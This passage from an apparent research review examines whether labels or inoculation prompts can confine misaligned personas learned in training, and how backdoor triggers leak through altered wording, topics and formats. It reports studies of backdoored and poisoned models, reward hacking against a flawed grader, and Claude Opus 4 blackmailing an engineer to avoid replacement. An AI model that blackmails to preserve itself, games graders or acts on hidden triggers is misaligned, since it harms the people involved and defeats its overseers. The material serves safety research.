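The filters may explain some of the difference. The first accepted only 22% of Qwen's answers and the other 45%, so the first may have selected answers that were unusual even for Qwen. Another test by the same researchers supports this explanation. They collected answers from five models and ranked them by the probability that the model in training assigned to them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the exact prompt rose from 0.2% with the most probable answers to 8.7% with the fourth-ranked ones. In Qwen, it rose from 2.7% to 15.8%. The probability of the answers therefore seems to matter more than which model wrote them.

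Training on written reasoning reduced misalignment in one model. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen answers that came with reasoning, in which Qwen could explain that the user wanted a wrong answer. Misalignment under the exact prompt was 3.1%, compared with 6.3% after training on the same answers without the reasoning. Both figures are well below the 18.4% in the table, but the model with that rate learned from different answers, so only the drop from 6.3% to 3.1% can be attributed to the reasoning. Training Qwen on DeepSeek's reasoning brought no improvement, and its rate was 17.0%.

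Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well when a behaviour is already strongly associated with evil, but the order of results they cite gives this idea little support. The results were nearly 100% for the Hitler persona, up to 31% for insecure code and 11.6% for false trivia. The first figure measures how often a model gives Hitler's name, while the others measure misaligned answers. The Hitler models scored 13% for misaligned answers, below the insecure-code models. If the idea is right, it would be a problem for stories about hostile AI, in which the character's bad intentions are often central.

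### Misspelled, reordered and partial triggers

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) tested smaller changes to the backdoor trigger "James Bond". Reversing the words greatly weakened the attack, so the model had learned their order as well as the words themselves. "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" were less effective than the original but still had a noticeable effect, apparently because the model represents the substituted words much like the originals.

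*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) reports a wider range of changes to a trigger for a model that controls a robot. The trigger was a bracketed word in the robot's instructions. The attack also needed a second trigger outside the text, which the researchers kept in place throughout.

| Change to the written trigger | How often the robot failed as the attacker intended |
|---|---|
| Lower case or added spaces | 69%, the same as the original |
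| Moved to the middle of the sentence | 52% |
| Replaced by "KEY" in brackets | 48% |
| Replaced by "STOP" in brackets | 32% |
| Moved to the start of the instruction | 20% |
| Replaced by ordinary words such as "disrupt" or "attack now" | 0% |
| Removed | 0% |

This model had learned to respond to brackets more than to the meaning of the word inside them. Writing the trigger in lower case made no difference, and bracketed words it had never seen as triggers worked up to about half the time. A developer who writes a label as a bracketed tag could have the same problem if other bracketed tags are rare in the training text. Banning paraphrases of the label would not help, because a tag with an unrelated meaning could also activate the persona.

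In He and colleagues' experiments, translation into Chinese and back largely disabled a trigger with fixed wording but had little effect on a trigger based on a kind of request.

Models can also learn to require exact wording. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues trained models on six pairs of wanted and unwanted traits and added a password to the inoculation prompt. Examples with the unwanted trait carried the correct password, while some clean examples carried a wrong one. The researchers tested nine wrong passwords and three altered forms of the correct one. In every pair, all of these produced much less of the unwanted trait than the correct password did. The correct password also had much less effect without the rest of the inoculation prompt.

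Much of this precision probably comes from the wrong passwords, which give the model examples where almost everything matches the trigger but the behaviour is still good. In the toy model, such examples reduce the effect of features that a near-copy shares with the label.

### Would a meaningless token be harder to copy?

A user is unlikely to type an arbitrary code by accident, and longer triggers also make accidental activation less likely. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), ordinary requests activated a one-word trigger about 1% of the time and a five-word trigger about 0.1% of the time. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) found that a rare word gave a slightly sharper boundary than the ordinary word "exactly".

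An arbitrary string can fail as an inoculation prompt. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a meaningless marker as the system prompt, the model still became broadly misaligned. In Riché and Warncke's experiments, by contrast, irrelevant sentences suppressed some traits, so a meaningless marker may work as a switch in some settings but not others.

Training can give a label a meaning it lacked. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish text in capitals, with "You are Bob" as the inoculation prompt. The model learned to use capitals without learning to use Spanish everywhere, much as it did when the prompt explicitly told it to speak Spanish. The same method worked less well for "You are Alice", which they had linked to capitals.

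O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did this on a much larger scale with a newly invented token. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well except in a special context, which is named by the token and described as a place for safety research. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with system prompts that contained the token in various phrasings.

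They then tested the model with the prompt "You are an AI assistant" and with versions that added "in quarantine mode", "in sandbox mode" or "in simulation mode". None of these prompts contained the token.

| System prompt | Risky advice | Average misalignment on six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No mode mentioned | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

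A comparison model given the same harmful training without the special documents scored 49% and 41%. An ordinary English word therefore cancelled all of the new token's protection on risky advice and most of it on the other tests.

The three words fit the meaning the documents gave the token, but the phrase "in … mode" could also explain the result, since it resembled the phrasing of the training prompts. Testing a neutral phrase such as "in breakfast mode" would help distinguish these explanations. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still brought out misconduct, though the size of the effect varied widely between runs. O'Brien and colleagues found the synonyms by asking the models what the token meant, which an attacker could also do.

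A new token prevents accidental exact copies, but it needs a meaning to inoculate well, and people can express that meaning in ordinary words. Developers could instead avoid written labels by using removable weights in place of a prompt, as *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) and related work do.

### What carries over to labels in pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues' experiment is the closest to labelled fiction, because the model read documents about misbehaving AIs before it learned to be an assistant. Before the fine-tuning on harmful advice, it gave no risky advice under any of the four prompts in the table and averaged only 2% on the other tests. Training on hundreds of millions of tokens about AIs that misbehave when a label is present had not been enough to make similar English phrases trigger the misconduct. That is encouraging for Turner's proposal, but the documents repeatedly said that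 the AIs behaved well elsewhere, and few novels include such a statement.

Unlike ordinary inoculation, pretraining also includes many unlabelled news articles and reviews that contain words such as "hostile" and "AI". Those words alone therefore don't reliably predict whether a hostile character will follow, which should make the gate less sensitive to shared keywords. This is consistent with earlier experiments, in which backdoors became more exact with further clean training.

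Ordinary text contains far fewer examples that contrast with a label's form and position. If only hostile stories begin with a tag, training doesn't teach the model to distinguish that tag from others. Korbak and colleagues avoided this by labelling every sentence as good or bad, so the presence of a label didn't indicate which kind of sentence followed. Turner's proposal, however, labels only the unwanted text.

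The benefits of training a model on its own outputs probably don't extend to training it on novels and scripts. People write these, often in styles far from a chatbot's, and they rarely explain why the reader shouldn't copy a character's conduct. A developer could add such explanations, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their documents.

The results for opposite instructions are harder to apply to labels, because a system prompt tells an assistant what to do, while a label at the start of a document describes the text that follows. After chat training, a user's version of the label would usually appear inside a message, where it never appeared during training. The robot experiment suggests that changing a trigger's position in this way can weaken it considerably without disabling it.

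A reworded label can also act as a request for a story with a hostile character, which makes its effect harder to measure. A test should therefore check whether the assistant itself adopts the character's aims.

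## Can contexts without the label switch the persona on?

Fine-tuned models can show a gated persona without its trigger. Several experiments have drawn misaligned answers with questions that shared only a topic or format with harmful training examples and contained no deliberately chosen trigger. Nobody has run such an experiment on labelled fiction. But even if a developer withholds the label, users can still write about robots, ask for a role-play or tell an assistant that its replacement arrives tomorrow, and the labelled stories are about these same things.

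### Fishing trips and code templates

Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes in which every dish with fish or seafood contained poison and no other dish did. For example, the baked cod included crushed oleander leaves, while the potato pierogi were safe to eat. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked eight questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a maritime one.

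After training on the 20% mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about guests for a seafood dinner party. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these questions, and it scored as well on a test of truthfulness as it had before training. The rates for the maritime versions rose with the share of poisonous recipes in the mixture, which suggests that the recipes caused the effect, not the wording of the questions.

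The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which misbehaved on several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous. In both models, the misconduct went well beyond food, so a topic from the training data had brought out something closer to a generally bad character than a narrow habit of writing poisonous recipes.

A format can do the same. In the mixtures of insecure code and harmless chats described earlier, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers under the Python-like template at nearly the same rate whether insecure code made up 20% or 90% of the data. GPT-4.1 gave them more often, at rates of 31.2% and 43.3%. Without the template, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90%. With the template, some answers were misaligned even when insecure code was 5% of the data.

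Putting the question inside the skeleton of a web application instead of that template also worked, as did giving the model a blank Python variable to fill in. A note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a weaker effect. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of harmless chats and bad advice about computer security. The cue "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner", which many users might type, brought out misaligned answers.

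The earlier experiment, in which text about preparing a class led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers, is harder to interpret. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same text, but that text combined several cues that the experiment doesn't separate: a mention of a class, a placeholder in capital letters like those in code templates, and a note about legitimate purposes. With a web-application template that didn't mention teaching, the GPT-4.1 models clearly misbehaved only on a question about gender roles, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect.

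### Any feature that separates the text will do

Training rewards a model for using whatever helps it predict the next token. In the recipe data, every fish dish was poisonous and every pierogi was safe, so fish perfectly predicted poison. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can lower its loss on such data either by shifting its behaviour everywhere or by tying the bad behaviour to features of the context. Harmless examples discourage the general shift but not the tie to context. Context mattered even without harmless examples, since GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to plain questions and 65% of the time when the prompt evoked coding.

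With labelled fiction, the label and the story's subject arrive together. Adding a term for the subject to the earlier toy model gives

P(hostile) = σ(*a* + *b*ℓ + *cf*)

where ℓ is 1 if the label is present and *f* is 1 if the text is a story about a threatened AI. Suppose every such story carries the label and nothing else does. The training data then determine only the sum *b* + *c*. With *a* = −4, a model with *b* = 8 and *c* = 0 fits the data exactly as well as one with *b* = 2 and *c* = 6. Given such a story without the label, the first model is hostile 2% of the time and the second 88%. Only unlabelled stories on the same subject, in which the AI behaves well, can tell the two models apart during training.

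This counts against the earlier idea of labelling generously. Labelling every story about AI keeps the hostile ones out of the unlabelled text, but it also removes the examples that would teach the model to ignore the subject and respond to the label. It is probably safer to use a labeller that marks few harmless stories by mistake, and to add unlabelled stories in which an AI faces the same pressures and acts decently.

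A label and its subject may rely on some of the same components inside the network. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that switch the language of a model's answers. The trigger acted largely through the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that already handled the output language. If a label for hostile AI also relies on existing components, an ordinary story about a hostile AI should activate many of them without the label, though this is an inference from a very different behaviour.

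Accidental cues of this kind are common in ordinary post-training. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several to the publicly released training data of Ai2's open model Tülu 3. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, with 85% of the occurrences in one set of coding problems, and the trained model sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code. About 250 other examples correct false premises, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true statements in the same form as well, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

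Murray and colleagues then retrained models with different amounts of this data. Removing the false-inventor examples reduced the error, and so did adding examples that accepted true claims in the same format. The second result supports the point about well-behaved AIs in unlabelled stories, since the added examples break the link between the format and the behaviour. Some of the associations persisted through reinforcement learning. For example, models still invented the output of software tools when a mathematics problem contained typesetting commands, even after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

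### The Terminator's year

In the cases so far, the cue appeared in the training examples. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which it didn't, called an inductive backdoor. The model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, although the two never appear together in the fine-tuning data.

The researchers trained a model on benevolent goals that fit the Terminator in *Terminator 2*, a machine sent to protect a boy. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the machine in the first film, which arrives in that year to kill the boy's future mother. The fine-tuning had taught the model the opposite, so the link between the date and the killing must have come from what it already knew about the films.

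This is the closest evidence on fictional AI characters, and it shows a problem with Turner's plan to keep hostile stories in the training data. In this experiment, knowing a story's plot was enough to supply a trigger. Labelling the script might not help, because film reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan discussions contain the same plot, and a labeller looking for hostile fiction might reasonably leave them unmarked.

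The case is a limited guide to ordinary assistants, because the date mattered only after the researchers had trained the model to pursue this character's goals. Nothing in the result suggests that a chatbot without such training would turn violent if told that the year was 1984. The Terminator is also an unusually poor choice of character to imitate, since the protector and the killer in the films share a face and a name. Cloud's proposal to name the assistant with a new symbol avoids this particular problem, because a newly invented character has no villainous counterpart in the pretraining text.

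### How the goblins got out

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a habit of mentioning creatures spread from one ChatGPT personality to other contexts. Users could select a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded answers that suited this personality, but the reward also favoured mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same problems without those words.

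The first sign was a 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of "goblin" after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. A later investigation found that the Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with the setting as without it, so the system prompt was a strong cue. But a third of the mentions came from responses without the setting. OpenAI also found that, during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, even though it applied the reward only with the prompt.

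OpenAI's explanation is that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behaviour stays in the condition where it was rewarded, and that reusing the model's outputs then spread it further. The model mentioned goblins more often, some of its answers became fine-tuning examples, and the next round of training strengthened the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other suspect words, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4.

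A playful prompt alone probably doesn't explain so much spread. Zhao and colleagues used supervised examples to teach a model to mention goblins under their "playful mentor" prompt, and the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. ChatGPT had gone through many more stages of training, and Zhao and colleagues found that training under the default persona makes later habits spread more widely. The two cases also used different models and methods, so this comparison can only suggest a possible explanation.

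For labelled fiction, the main concern is the reuse of outputs. A developer might well use a negative label to produce convincing villains for a game, or examples of bad behaviour for training a safety classifier. If those texts later entered another model's training data without the label, they would teach the bad behaviour directly to that model's default persona. This is a prediction. Safety training should help, because it penalises hostile answers in the contexts it covers, whereas no one was checking answers for goblins during training.

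### Hostile stories the labeller missed

A story the labeller misses does its damage more directly, because it is in the unlabelled text from the start. In the earlier labeller example, only 2.6% of the unlabelled documents were hostile, but that is an average over all documents about AI, and the share can be much higher for particular subjects.

Suppose that 10,000 of those documents are stories about an AI facing shutdown, and that the AI turns on people in 8,000 of them. A labeller that catches 90% of hostile stories and wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones leaves 800 hostile and 1,900 harmless stories unlabelled, so about 30% of the unlabelled shutdown stories are hostile. If the labeller catches only 60% of the hostile shutdown stories, perhaps because the AI in them is polite and deceives people rather than attacking them, the figure rises to 63%. A model trained on this text would probably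 learn to predict betrayal in shutdown stories without the label, even if hostile stories are rare in the unlabelled text as a whole.

It is uncertain how many missed stories it takes to matter. In Murray and colleagues' study, 220 examples among 940,000 were enough to train Tülu 3 to name Ai2 as its creator, and the model sometimes also attributed other companies' models to Ai2. However, hardly anything else in that post-training data dealt with who had made an AI, whereas missed stories compete with a large amount of harmless text about AI.

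*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to a direct test, because it added unlabelled documents about misbehaving AI to ordinary text. As the earlier table showed, adding them throughout training slightly raised the rate of misaligned choices on questions with matching documents, before any post-training. On the 1,503 questions without matching documents, the rate was 40% whether or not the documents were added. So when the bad examples were spread thinly through training, the model learned little from them that applied to other situations.

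The rate on the questions without matching documents rose to 60% when the researchers added the documents only in midtraining, and to 68% when they added them in the last 1% of training. Much of the difference remained after post-training. With no system prompt, these two models chose the misaligned action 38% and 39% of the time, compared with 29% for the model trained on ordinary text. A developer who can carefully label only some of the data should therefore probably prioritise the last stages of pretraining. However, stories would probably have had a smaller effect than these dense documents.

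The same paper gives a rough upper limit on the harm from missed labels. A labeller that missed every hostile story would leave the developer with an ordinary, unlabelled model. After post-training, on the questions without matching documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action about 5 percentage points more often than a model trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The gap was 13 points when the system prompt told both models that they were AI assistants. These figures are only a guide because the filter was so broad, and a test with two fixed answers can't detect every kind of misconduct.

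Cleaning up more of the text won't necessarily reduce misaligned answers to every question, either. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on mixtures with less insecure code gave fewer misaligned answers on average. But when offered one wish under the code template, some of these models gave more misaligned answers than models trained on mixtures with more insecure code. The researchers checked this by training six models on each of three mixtures, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

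### Role-play, science fiction and talk of shutdown

The last column of this table contains only predictions. The tests in the middle column used other training data, mostly in fine-tuning.

| Context without the label | Closest test so far | Prediction for labelled fiction |
|---|---|---|
| A request to play an AI character | The Hitler persona returned under "When roleplaying, be funny!" | A character whom the user left neutral turns hostile |
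| A science-fiction setting | Maritime questions after poisonous fish recipes | A long story brings out the persona more than a brief mention |
| Talk of shutdown or replacement | Blackmail tests on models with unlabelled fiction in their training data | The situation acts as a cue unless safety training covers it |
| A plot like those the labeller missed | Unlabelled documents about misbehaving AI | Subtle misconduct leaks more than open violence |

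In role-play, playing a hostile character is a failure only if the user didn't ask for one. For example, a user might ask for a ship's computer without describing its character, and the model might play one that turns against the crew. Even that may be an ordinary guess about what makes a good story, so the model has to be compared with one trained on the same fiction without labels.

Science-fiction settings are a problem of accumulating evidence. When a base model continues a story, the missing label counts against a hostile turn, but each sentence can count in favour:

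log-odds of hostility = log-odds given no label + Σ log [p(sentence | hostile story) / p(sentence | harmless story)]

In the labeller example, the odds that an unlabelled story is hostile are 1 to 38. If each sentence of a user's story is twice as likely in a hostile story as in a harmless one, six sentences make the story more likely to be hostile than harmless. A labeller that catches 99% of hostile stories and wrongly marks 1% of the others lowers the starting odds to about 1 to 400, so it takes nine sentences. Cutting the share of hostile stories in the unlabelled text about tenfold therefore adds three sentences to the number needed.

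The calculation assumes that the model is an ideal reader and that the sentences are independent evidence, and neither is quite true. It also describes a base model, whereas chat training pulls an assistant strongly towards its default persona, so the real number of sentences should be higher. But the general result probably holds, because the label's absence is a fixed amount of evidence and a user can always add more evidence by writing more sentences.

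Researchers have thoroughly tested contexts that mention shutdown, but only on models whose training text had no labels. In up to 96% of runs of one scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the behaviour came from pretraining and post-training had failed to discourage it. They now think the second explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. Under a scaled-down version of that training, a smaller model's misconduct fell only slightly before levelling off.

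If that is correct, and the influence came mainly from science fiction, as they suspect, the scenario worked much as a label would. It described a situation familiar from fiction but not from safety training, and the model behaved like the AIs in that fiction. Labelling the fiction might weaken this effect, because the model would have learned to expect a label on such stories, which this scenario lacks. Or the situation might stand in for the label, as the sea did with the fish recipes. The existing results don't favour either prediction.

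Anthropic removed the behaviour by other means. Training the model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very like the test cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values cut it to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked equally well. Anthropic's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test. But good behaviour in this test doesn't automatically carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training.

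## Can the trigger be narrowed or disabled?

Developers have narrowed and disabled triggers in fine-tuned models, sometimes with only a few hundred extra examples. After narrowing, the exact label still brings out the persona, but near-copies and similar contexts no longer do. Disabling a trigger stops the label itself from bringing out the persona. In the toy model, where the label adds *b* to a general tendency *a*, narrowing keeps *b* for the label but stops any of it from being added for other prompts, and disabling reduces *b* to zero.

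If the label was only meant to protect the default persona during training, the developer loses little by disabling it afterwards. A developer who also wants to produce villains for games may prefer to keep the label and narrow it, but some narrowing methods also strengthen the exact trigger.

### Holding the default persona in place

Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples puts no limit on how the model changes when the label is absent. Zhao and colleagues add a limit, which they call persona-preserving regularization. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, f₀. While the new model f_θ learns from examples with the label ℓ, the developer also gives both models user messages with no system prompt and penalises any difference between their answers:

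loss(θ) = −E[log f_θ(*y* | ℓ, *x*)] + E[D_KL(f₀(· | *x*) ‖ f_θ(· | *x*))]

Here D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*y*) log [P(*y*)/Q(*y*)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as those probabilities diverge.

A variant called replay needs only ordinary training data. The developer samples answers from the original model without a system prompt and mixes them into the training set. Training on these samples minimises −E[log f_θ(*y* | *x*)] for answers drawn from f₀, which differs from the divergence only by a constant, so the two versions have the same target.

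To test whether the trigger can be narrowed or disabled, Zhao and colleagues trained models to reward-hack under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". This prompt is so close to the default that reward hacking learned under it normally spreads to all other prompts.

| Model and method | Reward hacking under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 69.0% | 69.5% |
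| Qwen3-4B, divergence penalty | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, replay | 85.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, divergence penalty | 86.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replay | 86.7% | 25.0% |

The method worked well in both models, although Llama still reward-hacked about a quarter of the time under other prompts. In Qwen, confining the behaviour to the training prompt also made that prompt a more reliable trigger.

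The same penalty nearly eliminated leakage from the four artificial triggers described earlier, which the researchers had paired with risky financial advice.

| Trigger | Misaligned answers under other prompts, ordinary training | With the penalty | With the penalty and the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session number | 48.8% | 3.3% | 68.8% |
| A random code | 49.3% | 4.6% | 61.3% |
| A date in 2031 | 40.3% | 2.1% | 59.5% |
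| "You are a homunculus" | 27.7% | 2.4% | 61.1% |

This largely removes the earlier objection to meaningless codes. With the penalty, the session number had the greatest narrowness of the four.

But the five other prompts in this test were the default with no system message, a generic assistant prompt and three personas, none of which resembled a trigger. Another session number would differ from the default in much the same way as the real one, and the penalty doesn't train the model to treat the two differently. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the model responds to near-copies of the trigger.

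A developer could probably reduce leakage in similar contexts by including role-play, talk of shutdown and requests for robot stories in the reference messages, because the penalty would then apply directly where leakage is most likely. The original model has to handle those messages well, though, since the penalty also preserves its faults.

The method suits a developer who adds labelled stories to a finished chatbot. A model at the start of pretraining has no default persona to preserve, but the unlabelled text probably serves partly as replay, because the model keeps learning from it what to write when the label is absent.

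In reinforcement learning, a version of the penalty prevented the behaviour even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function that ran without an error. After ordinary training, the model exploited this flaw in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade reward hacking. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four test prompts, and accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% after ordinary training and 38.0% before training.

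Zhao and colleagues think the penalty worked this way because a model in reinforcement learning has to find an exploit by chance before training can reward it, and the penalty made that less likely. Stories about hostile AI already demonstrate the behavior, so the model doesn't have to discover it. The supervised results are therefore a better guide to labelled fiction, and in those the trigger stayed equally strong or grew stronger.

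### Choosing which examples carry the label

Standard inoculation prompting adds the same prompt to every training example. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes stratified inoculation prompting, which leaves the prompt off examples that are free of the unwanted trait. The developer

1. picks out a small set of examples that are almost certainly clean, here 5% of the data;
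2. repeats them until they fill 25% of the training positions;
3. gives these examples varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait; and
4. gives every other example the inoculation prompt.

The varied prompts are of four kinds: neutral prompts such as "Be helpful", irrelevant statements such as one about how long honey keeps, requests for the opposite of the unwanted trait, and instructions not to follow the inoculation prompt, which they quote. The last two kinds should help against the negated prompts that reactivated behaviour in earlier experiments.

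The researchers then measured leakage under six families of prompts that didn't request the trait, including negations, prompts with shared keywords and prompts from a related field. The scores below measure how strongly the unwanted trait appears on a scale from 0 to 100, not the percentage of answers that show it.

| Unwanted trait | Prompt on every example | Prompt left off clean examples | Trained only on clean examples |
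|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Writing in capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Leakage fell for every trait, and for poetic style it ended below the level of a model trained only on clean examples. Much of the leakage remained for financial advice, judging by the model's score of 8.0 under a standard prompt before any of this training. In all three harmful-advice tests, the worst leakage came from prompts with the same sentence structure as the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice" in place of "You give reckless financial advice".

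Part of the improvement comes from repeating the clean examples, which helped even when every example kept the inoculation prompt. Changing the prompts on the clean examples helped further. It is less clear whether the method protects against the harmless-looking cues that Dubiński and colleagues found. In a small replication of one of their experiments, 5 of 742 answers were misaligned with the standard method and 6 of 731 with the stratified one, too few to tell the methods apart.

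Turner's proposal already resembles the stratified method, because only the unwanted text carries the label. Results from standard inoculation prompting therefore probably overstate how much labelled fiction would leak, as long as the unlabelled text includes good examples on the same subjects.

### When the labeller makes mistakes

The Center on Long-Term Risk also tested imperfect sorting. The average leakage score was 22.4 with perfect sorting, 29.7 when 5% of the supposedly clean examples showed the unwanted trait, and 43.8 when 25% did. The 5% case involved only about a dozen distinct bad examples out of 250, although each appeared about five times in training. Mistakenly adding the inoculation prompt to clean examples was almost harmless, with a leakage score of 20.1 even when half of the examples with the prompt were clean.

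This supports labelling generously. The earlier objection applies when the developer labels every story about AI, but in these experiments a clean set on the same subjects always remained. So a developer could label every doubtful story, leave unlabelled a smaller set of stories about AI that are certainly good, and repeat those. However, the errors in the experiment were random, and a real labeller is more likely to miss a particular kind of story.

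Generous labelling also weakened the trigger, as expected from the invented labelling figures. The researchers call this backdoor dilution. When they replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the unwanted trait under that prompt fell roughly in line with the share of bad answers left. Leakage elsewhere stayed low on average. Even with half the bad answers replaced, the prompt still brought out a substantial amount of the trait, so the method doesn't disable the trigger. It also makes the label less useful for writing villains, because the labelled text contains more harmless characters.

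### Passwords and a dedicated token

In the password experiment described earlier, the Center on Long-Term Risk narrowed the trigger further. It added a clause to the inoculation prompt stating that the prompt applied only when the word "dziew" was present, and it paired near-copies of this trigger with good answers.

The next table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions after training on harmful advice. The "worst alternative" is the highest rate when the password was missing, wrong or altered. The last column gives the rate for models trained on the same examples without any passwords and tested under the inoculation prompt.

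| Training data | Correct password | Worst alternative | Correct password, ordinary assistant prompt | No passwords in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 76.8% | 16.4% | 15.6% | 66.6% |
| Sports advice | 49.6% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 25.9% |
| Medical advice | 71.0% | 14.6% | 25.0% | 58.6% |

The trigger is much narrower than in most inoculation experiments, but anyone who learns the password gets a more misaligned persona than the ordinary inoculation prompt brings out in models trained without passwords. For sports advice, the misalignment rate was nearly twice as high.

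The medical model also gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time when given the password without the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.0% before training. Putting the password in square brackets may also partly trigger sycophancy. This version scored 39.6 in the sycophancy test, compared with 22 to 27 for wrong passwords and 75.1 for the correct one, but the estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 21.4 to 68.0.

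A small pilot replaced the word with a reserved special token, an unused entry in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. This is the closest fine-tuning analogue of a dedicated label that users cannot type. The unwanted trait was writing in a poetic style, and the researchers trained only one model. Its poetic-style score was

- 74.4 with the inoculation prompt and the token;
- 17.3 with the inoculation prompt and no token;
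- between 9.3 and 13.4 with the inoculation prompt and a wrong password;
- 12.8 and 14.9 with the inoculation prompt and typed imitations of the token in capitals or full-width letters; and
- 20.0 with the token and an ordinary assistant prompt.

The ordinary word had scored 29.9 with an ordinary assistant prompt, so the token's effect may depend more on the rest of the prompt, but one training run can't establish that. The result for the typed imitations is more useful. They look like the token to a person, but the model receives different tokens, and they had no more effect than leaving the token out. A developer could apply the same training to fiction by putting wrong tags on harmless stories, so that a tag no longer predicts hostility.

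Evidence from earlier in training is less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues taught models the meaning of a new token through documents about misbehaving AIs. The method worked well in a 120-billion-parameter model, but its benefits did not carry over reliably to 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family. It also did not outperform standard inoculation prompting. A dedicated token therefore doesn't narrow a gate by itself, and the contrasting examples around it probably matter more.

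### Replacing the prompt with removable weights

*Inoculation Adapters* avoids written triggers altogether. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that a developer can attach to a network or take off again. The method has three steps:

1. The developer trains an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. These can come from a different source than the main training data.
2. The developer attaches this adapter, freezes it, and trains a new adapter on data that contains both wanted and unwanted traits.
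3. The developer discards the adapter with the unwanted trait and deploys the model with the new one.

During step 2 the combined model already shows the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the new adapter to learn it. An inoculation prompt works on the same principle, but this method has no phrase for a user to guess.

Riché and colleagues searched for accidental triggers in three set-ups, using system prompts from six categories. After ordinary inoculation, the unwanted trait returned under prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or belonged to the same field. With the plain adapter, they found no new triggers in any category, since the one small increase, under shared keywords, also occurred in the untrained model.

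An extended test with nine categories of prompt and two more set-ups reached similar conclusions. The categories were no prompt, irrelevant prompts, the original inoculation prompt, rewordings of it, negations of it, prompts with a similar structure, prompts with shared keywords, prompts from the same field, and five benign prompts from Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. In the set-up with harmful financial advice, triggers remained after ordinary inoculation among the prompts with a similar structure, those with shared keywords, and the five benign prompts.

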